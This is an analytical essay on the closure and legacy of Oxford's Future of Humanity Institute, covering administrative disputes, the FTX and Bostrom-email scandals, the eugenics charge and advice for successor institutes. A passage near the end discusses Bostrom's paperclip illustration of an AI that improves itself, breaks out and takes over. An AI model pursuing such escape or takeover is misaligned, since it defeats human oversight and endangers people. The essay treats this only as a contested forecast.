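A shortage of administrators does not fully explain the closure, however. FHI had money that might have paid for more of them, and it is unclear why the two sides never agreed to this. FHI's senior staff also discussed moving the institute to the Faculty of Physics, which would have relieved the philosophers of administering it. Ough reports only their suspicion that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the plan. If they were right, this would be strong evidence of hostility, since an overworked department ought to have been glad to see FHI go.

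Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty. The announcement promised a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI, and Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI with new staff. The lab shows that the Faculty was willing to house research on the future of AI. It is weaker evidence that the Faculty had the administrative capacity to keep FHI, because a small new lab may need far less administration than FHI did.

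### FHI's own management

The main source for the opposing account is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI from 2011 to 2015 and managed much of its administration. After the closure, he objected that former colleagues were telling a one-sided story. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled, for example, that when he arrived, FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked whatever they wanted to do. He began meeting the administrator once a month to explain FHI's plans and work out how to carry them out. Nearly all of them were possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or inform someone it had left out. Those omissions had made a lot of extra work for the administrator. The administrator later worked overtime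 to help FHI meet deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

Other offences were small but irritating. The university criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the Faculty ended up paying the monthly charges.

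Bostrom's admirers reply that the same stubbornness protected FHI's research. They argue that an institute that tries hard to please its university will drift toward safe, conventional work. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees that Bostrom's refusal to compromise helped keep FHI independent, and he thinks the goodwill it lost the institute was sometimes worth losing. But he argues that following the university's procedures rarely affected the research, so FHI could have been unusual in its ideas and still been easy to deal with in everything else.

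Ó hÉigeartaigh's example shows that cooperation worked in 2011, when FHI was much smaller, but not that it would have prevented the freeze nine years later. He himself expects that by then both sides were too entrenched for monthly meetings to help. He had some knowledge of the later period, since he was still trying to find a solution with Oxford in 2022. Another former administrator, who dealt with the Faculty for three and a half years, divides the blame differently but takes his account seriously.

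Owen Cotton-Barratt's criticism covers years more relevant to the closure. He led the Research Scholars Programme and resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. Ough, who read the letter, describes its tone as gentle.

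Somebody other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it set FHI back by about a year administratively. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which was already in force. It matters because a senior colleague who admired Bostrom described the problem in private while there was still time to fix it. In 2024 Cotton-Barratt still thought Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI".

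Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was harsher, telling Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs that things were going wrong. She said stubbornness might suit a philosopher, but not the head of an institute in a "deeply political" environment.

Sandberg concedes a good deal of this. In a section headed "Where we failed", he writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable, long-term relationship with the Faculty, and that its staff made "serious missteps" in messages to other parts of the university because they misjudged how people would take them. He also thinks that FHI kept its informal early structure for too long, and that it "somewhat failed" to add the structure a larger organisation needs without becoming either rigid or too dependent on a few people. These admissions are more credible because he otherwise blames the Faculty.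 But they appear forty pages after the history, where he presents the Faculty as the only cause of FHI's decline in its final years.

In 2019, FHI's staff wrote a shared list of threats to the institute's survival and voted on the entries. One participant told Ough that many people had suggested some version of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. This suggests that the freeze was not wholly unexpected, although Ough writes that it came as a shock. In one later attempt to gain more autonomy, FHI had Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, make the case directly to the vice-chancellor. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

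These two explanations are compatible, because rigid rules do more harm to an institute that handles them badly, and careless paperwork causes more trouble when the host is short of administrators. They differ on whether a more diplomatic director could have kept FHI open. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that FHI made many avoidable mistakes. Bostrom's account suggests that diplomacy could only have delayed the closure because the two cultures were too far apart.

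### Damage to reputation

Some outside observers have suggested that FHI had become an embarrassment to Oxford. Sandberg's report mentions neither of the scandals they have in mind.

The first was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to effective altruism, and a court later convicted him of fraud. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, suggested that the collapse "may have had something to do with" the closure and that effective altruism was probably unwelcome in Oxford's philosophy department. FHI was close to the movement. Ough recalls a summer when half the people in Trajan House, including FHI staff, seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. Ough reports no grant from him to FHI, and the freeze on fundraising would have made one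 hard to accept.

The second scandal concerned an email about offensive ways of speaking that Bostrom sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. As an example, he gave the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He wrote that this did not mean he disliked black people, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. He says he apologised within 24 hours.

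Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, was likely to publish the email, so he published it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January 2023. Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and repudiated it completely. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in cognitive ability. He added that whether genes contributed to differences between groups was outside his field, which many readers thought made the apology worse. The university and the Centre for Effective Altruism both condemned the views in the email.

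Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. It cleared him in August 2023, and a representative wrote that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to his duties, but within a few months the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts. When the institute closed, The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* described the closure alongside the movement's scandals and reported that Bostrom had resigned from Oxford.

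The scandals alone cannot explain the closure. The freeze began two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became public. FHI was already shrinking before either scandal, and with almost no hiring it would have kept shrinking without them.

The scandals could still have influenced the final decision. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and that it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him. This is some evidence, but both parties had reasons to prefer that answer. Bostrom would not want the email to have cost his colleagues their jobs, and the university could hardly punish him for an offence it had just cleared him of. The timing doesn't help much either, because the Faculty may have been waiting for the investigation to end, or it may have acted when it did because the last contracts were about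 to run out.

The email may also have mattered by reducing the time FHI had to negotiate its survival, even if it played no part in the Faculty's reasons for closing the institute. Throughout the later years, FHI's senior staff were looking for a way to save it. Besides the move to Physics, they considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or letting Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive handled management. During the suspension, staff who asked the university about FHI's future got no answer, because the university would discuss the matter only with the director, whom it had barred from discussing it. FHI thus lost up to seven months in which it might have negotiated.

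### The Global Priorities Institute

Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same Faculty, comes closest to testing these explanations. The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, and it also had offices in Trajan House. It employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and worked on many of FHI's subjects, including the long-term future, existential risk, AI and digital minds. In early 2023 it was still hiring, while FHI could not hire.

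It is hard to see why the Faculty would have spared the Global Priorities Institute if it froze FHI because it disliked effective altruism or thought the far future an unsuitable subject. A better explanation is that the two groups worked differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

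The Global Priorities Institute did the kinds of academic work the Faculty valued. Its *History of GPI* lists papers in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, 20 academic workshops, two named lecture series, and a training programme for economists whose alumni went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Ough calls the institute "less zany than FHI and more academically legible."

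The comparison cannot separate the effects of bureaucracy from those of management, though. The Global Priorities Institute may have had fewer problems because its leaders were better at dealing with the Faculty, or because philosophers and economists with conventional careers fitted the hiring rules. It was also much younger, so it had not built up a decade of bad feeling.

The comparison has also lost some of its force. The Global Priorities Institute, which Ough's 2025 book presents as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years. The institute's published history gives no reason. The Faculty may have turned against this kind of research, funders may have lost interest, or the leaders may have wanted to do something else. Until someone explains this closure, we can conclude only that an institute with similar interests could avoid FHI's fate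 for a while, which is too little to show that good behaviour would have made FHI safe.

### Records that could settle the dispute

Neither the university nor the Faculty appears to have published its reasons for the freeze, and accounts differ on who imposed it. Sandberg says the Faculty imposed it, while Ough says the university did. Minutes of the meetings that approved the freeze would show who made the decision and why.

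Several other records would help:

- A former member of staff recalls that the Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022 but never heard the result. The review should contain the Faculty's complaints, and FHI's response if it made one.
- Figures on how many hires, grants and visas the Faculty's administrators handled for FHI, compared with its other groups, would test the claim about operational bandwidth.
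- Letters about the proposed move to Physics would show whether the Faculty of Philosophy blocked it, and on what grounds.
- The papers behind the decision of late 2023 would show whether anyone raised FTX or the email.

Whatever notice FHI received of the freeze in 2020 would be the most useful document. One anonymous critic of Bostrom wrote in 2023 that the Faculty had meant the freeze to last only until FHI sorted out its administrative problems. If the notice set conditions that FHI could have met, the case against FHI's management is much stronger. If it set none, or if FHI met them and the freeze continued, the staff who suspected the Faculty of trying to stifle them were probably right.

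## Verdicts on FHI's legacy and on the report's advice

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute claimed to have helped in the early development of ideas such as existential risk and AI governance. It also counted showing that rigorous research on such large questions was possible as a major contribution. Some former staff credit it with much more, while some critics consider several of its ideas dangerous.

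### What admirers credit it with

Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher, replied to Sandberg's report on the Effective Altruism Forum with a list of 14 ideas for which he thought FHI deserved significant credit. Besides the unilateralist's curse and Drexler's AI services, the list includes moral trade, in which people with different moral views make deals that each believes will improve the world. It also includes the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom's suggestion that some future invention could make catastrophe almost certain unless the world changes how it governs itself. Moorhouse added that FHI had started serious research on AI governance, helped make engineered pandemics a global priority, and done early work on digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might have moral status.

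The forum user Arepo objected that an ordinary philosophy faculty would consider this a very short list for nearly two decades of work. That is probably true, but much of FHI's influence came through its people. Ough reports that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Owain Evans and two research scholars built a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still use. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations in 2021. FHI deserves only part of the credit for what people did after leaving, though it often found them early.

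Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, admired FHI for its independence. He argued on the forum that institutions in its position tend to give in to outside pressure, and that he knew of none that had resisted it for as long as FHI. He compared FHI favourably with two Cambridge centres associated with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but offered little evidence. After talking privately with other former staff, he accepted that a one-sided history of FHI would be a mistake.

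Admirers also disagree about whether the world still needs an FHI. Bostrom wrote on his website that it had "basically served out its purpose", because work of its kind now has much broader support. Carrick Flynn, a former administrator, thinks its mission is safe with the dozens of organisations that have taken it up. Sandberg believes FHI could have achieved far more. Habryka (2024) went further in *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, writing that no place remained where people could study humanity's future together in an open-ended way. These views conflict less than they seem to, because many organisations now work on AI safety and AI governance but few support open-ended speculation.

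### The eugenics charge

*'Eugenics on steroids'* (Anthony, 2024) was published in The Guardian twelve days after the closure, with a headline describing FHI's legacy as "toxic and contested". The phrase "eugenics on steroids" comes from Émile Torres, who also called FHI's work a "noxious ideology", as Cherwell reported. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children or which traits they inherit. In the twentieth century, governments acting on such ideas sterilised many people by force.

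Torres charges that longtermism is itself a form of this project. Ough writes that Torres and other critics took Bostrom's 1996 email and his apology as evidence that a hateful kind of eugenics motivated the movement. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* similarly placed human genetic enhancement and transhumanism in "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

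The historical link is real, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and Sandberg writes in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that transhumanism "begat rationalism that begat effective altruism". Torres has also cited a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, in which Bostrom considered whether humanity might slowly become less intelligent if intellectually accomplished people kept having fewer children. He called such pressures "dysgenic", a word from the eugenics tradition, but judged the process too slow to matter before new technology overtook it.

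The report's account of FHI's enhancement research contains both advocacy and caution. Sandberg writes that, from FHI's perspective, the present human condition is neither unchanging nor "the only or best state of being". Some of the work was about how to reason. In Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, for example, someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence considers whether it would be good to lower it. If that seems bad too, they need a reason to think that the present level happens to be about right. Without one, they may be favouring the status quo. The test does not settle who should receive an enhancement or who should decide.

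The research closest to the charge is a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. People who regard any selection for intelligence as eugenics will count this paper as eugenics. Defenders of enhancement usually argue that parents' free choices differ morally from a state's decisions about who may reproduce. Critics answer that free choices can also entrench inequality and contempt for people with less valued traits.

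FHI's researchers did consider coercion. Sandberg and colleagues at the Uehiro Centre studied drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love, and they warned in one paper that such drugs could become a high-tech conversion therapy for sexual minorities. On a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg cited a survey in which only 9 percent of people wanted a hypothetical pill that would make them kinder. He expected political struggles over how much "therapy and adjustment" societies would want for their citizens, but he did not recommend compulsion.

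The charge is weakest where it uses the founders' motives to argue against longtermism. Someone who opposes all genetic enhancement can still believe that future people matter and that we should try to prevent extinction. FHI's estimates of natural risk and its model of an AI race don't depend on enhancement either. But the founders' transhumanism matters to what they meant by humanity's "potential". Sandberg writes that FHI hoped for "wondrous and desirable posthumanities". Someone with that hope might consider it a permanent loss if people stayed much as they are, while others would be content with that future.

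Sandberg does not answer the charge or mention eugenics in his chapter on enhancement. He says FHI left the subject because AI and existential risk were more urgent and because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions.

### Doubts about the research

Carla Cremer told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps harmful to the understanding of global risk. She objects to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of danger. Ough gives the example of factory farms, which make pandemics that begin in animals more likely. Better protective equipment may limit such a pandemic, but it does nothing about the farms. FHI usually replied that a small institute could not expect quick results from working on causes that large. This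 is a reasonable defence of its priorities, but it doesn't show that treating the risks separately gives an accurate picture of them.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks one of Bostrom's best-known illustrations is out of date. In it, an AI told to make paperclips improves itself and turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Baum told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems instead of a single one that breaks out and takes over. He thought it harsh to call the older forecast a mistake, and said the technology might still develop along those lines. Developers' growing use of general models as agents makes that a real possibility. Baum also credited FHI with doing substantial research to back up its public prominence.

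FHI's warnings may also have encouraged people to build the AI it feared. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough suggests that executives like him might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This effect seems hard to measure. Ough thinks AI governance would have emerged without FHI, but that the world would have been slower to notice the dangers and would have had less expertise. Bostrom told him it was too early to tell whether FHI had been good or bad.

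### Advice for another FHI

Sandberg ends the report with advice to founders, but the advice draws on a single institute, so it is hard to tell whether a given habit helped FHI or FHI lasted despite it. One colleague he quotes doubted that anyone could copy FHI from a template, because so much depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

Sandberg advises that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of funding. FHI's history supports this, since FHI could not spend much of its largest grant, and in its early years it had to "chase academic funding pots". But flexible money was not enough to save it, because the university controlled its hiring. A founder would do well to ask who will fund the institute and who can stop it from spending the money.

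Sandberg also recommends working on subjects before they become fashionable. AI safety is the obvious success. Whole brain emulation, which FHI took up before its turn to AI, has grown but remains by his account a small and somewhat specialised field. Some subjects chosen this way will probably stay obscure. Sandberg accepts that risk because he thinks the most important action may be worth many times as much as the second most important. For the same reason, he tells founders to put choosing topics first.

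Sandberg warns against demanding conventional credentials, but FHI benefited from a very conventional one, its affiliation with Oxford. Cotton-Barratt wrote that FHI first drew on Oxford's prestige and later gave back more than it had taken. An institute outside a university can hire more freely, but it must find another way to get people to take its stranger ideas seriously.

Tolerating eccentrics and holding few planning meetings also helped the institute. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg explains that the big shared whiteboards let people see what their colleagues were working on without a meeting or an email. That works best when everyone passes the same wall every day, so it probably suited the early institute better than one with 40 staff. Sandberg concedes that having so little structure sometimes backfired.

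The "protective bubble" that Sandberg recommends for eccentrics also needed people to maintain it. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who began as an unpaid intern doing office chores, such as replacing the paper in the coffee machine, and went on to a badly paid administrative job. Flynn, who sent or read the 308 emails behind the joke unit "the Oxford", confirmed the stories of 21- and 22-hour days. He was grateful for the sacrifices but did not want others to imitate them, because they had done terrible damage to people's health, families and sometimes careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed, and wrote that in his time FHI praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed the problems that made them necessary, which contributed to his decision to leave. Sandberg's report quotes Bostrom's praise for these "heroic efforts", but its advice to founders does not warn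 against relying on them, which is its most serious omission.

### Short contracts

The most disputed advice is to copy FHI's short renewable contracts. Sandberg argues that, given Oxford's rules on dismissal, the contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates. He adds that they selected for people who loved the work "as opposed to careerists".

The philosopher Richard Chappell accepted that short contracts could suit untested junior researchers. But he pointed out that such contracts exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up a permanent post, and that these people are not careerists in any bad sense. Another forum user, ClimateDoc, expected the insecurity to harm people's mental health, and suggested that founders set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

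ClimateDoc's suggestion is the better lesson for most founders. Sandberg's main reason for short contracts is a problem with Oxford's employment rules, which an organisation that can dismiss people after a fair trial period doesn't have. Short contracts also made the freeze far more damaging. If all 40 people at FHI's peak had been on their first contracts and 30 percent had got extensions, 12 would have been left after three years without hiring. The real decline didn't follow this pattern exactly, since some staff had been there for many years and the freeze occasionally eased, but an institute with permanent staff would have had much longer to negotiate.

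Selecting for devotion may also have left FHI with too little internal disagreement. Sandberg suspects that its staff came to share a picture of the world and its future that "may have been in need for more constant challenge". He hopes for more institutes like FHI, with ways of thinking that differ from one institute to another. Hiring only people who want to do this work more than anything else seems a poor way to find those who doubt its assumptions, and academics with secure posts elsewhere may be better placed to voice such doubts.

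FHI may still have been more open than some of the groups that followed it. In a reply to *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, someone who knew both places compared it with Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many people work on AI safety. The writer guessed that a visitor's theory of how aliens might build AI would get fifteen minutes of discussion over lunch at Constellation, but might lead to three hours at a whiteboard and a draft paper at FHI. The writer also thought that questioning whether AI risk was real would have been easier at FHI. A Constellation regular answered that most people there had other jobs to do, whereas FHI had paid its researchers to follow their curiosity.

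### The successors

Within days of the closure, Habryka published a proposal for a new institute, which was an early attempt to use Sandberg's advice. He quoted most of Sandberg's list of advice and added two points from a conversation with Bostrom: a strong culture that guides people's choice of work, and competent staff to handle visas, fundraising and other practical matters. He wanted to house the institute at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. Ough's 2025 book still describes the institute only as a proposal.

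Other successors were more established by then. GovAI, independent since 2021, was helping to shape how governments and companies manage AI, and dozens of FHI's former staff worked in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, which he hoped would become "something akin to FHI for all of northern Europe". In the 2025 podcast, the Future of Life Institute discussed two of his manuscripts. He had set aside the first, about 1,400 pages on how far civilisation could expand, to write the second, a 600-page book on human autonomy in an age of AI.

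Bostrom became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. According to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisation registered as a company in August 2023, before the Faculty announced that it would not renew FHI's contracts. Its director, Toby Newberry, had also worked in FHI's circle at Oxford.

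Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no tie to the university, comes closest to reuniting FHI's researchers. It studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and Ough lists Ord, Moorhouse and MacAskill among its people. Its *Fin Moorhouse* page shows work on subjects as broad as FHI's, including a paper with MacAskill on preparing for an intelligence explosion, an article on space debris and a January 2026 article on whether flourishing is predetermined.

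Ough's book, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, is the most substantial later use of Sandberg's report. Ough adopts the report's description of how FHI found neglected subjects, nurtured them and let them go, but he also covers the critics and scandals that Sandberg left out. He concludes that no existing organisation is half as rich in philosophical ideas as FHI was. That may be true, but he is comparing 19 years of FHI's work with organisations that are mostly much younger.
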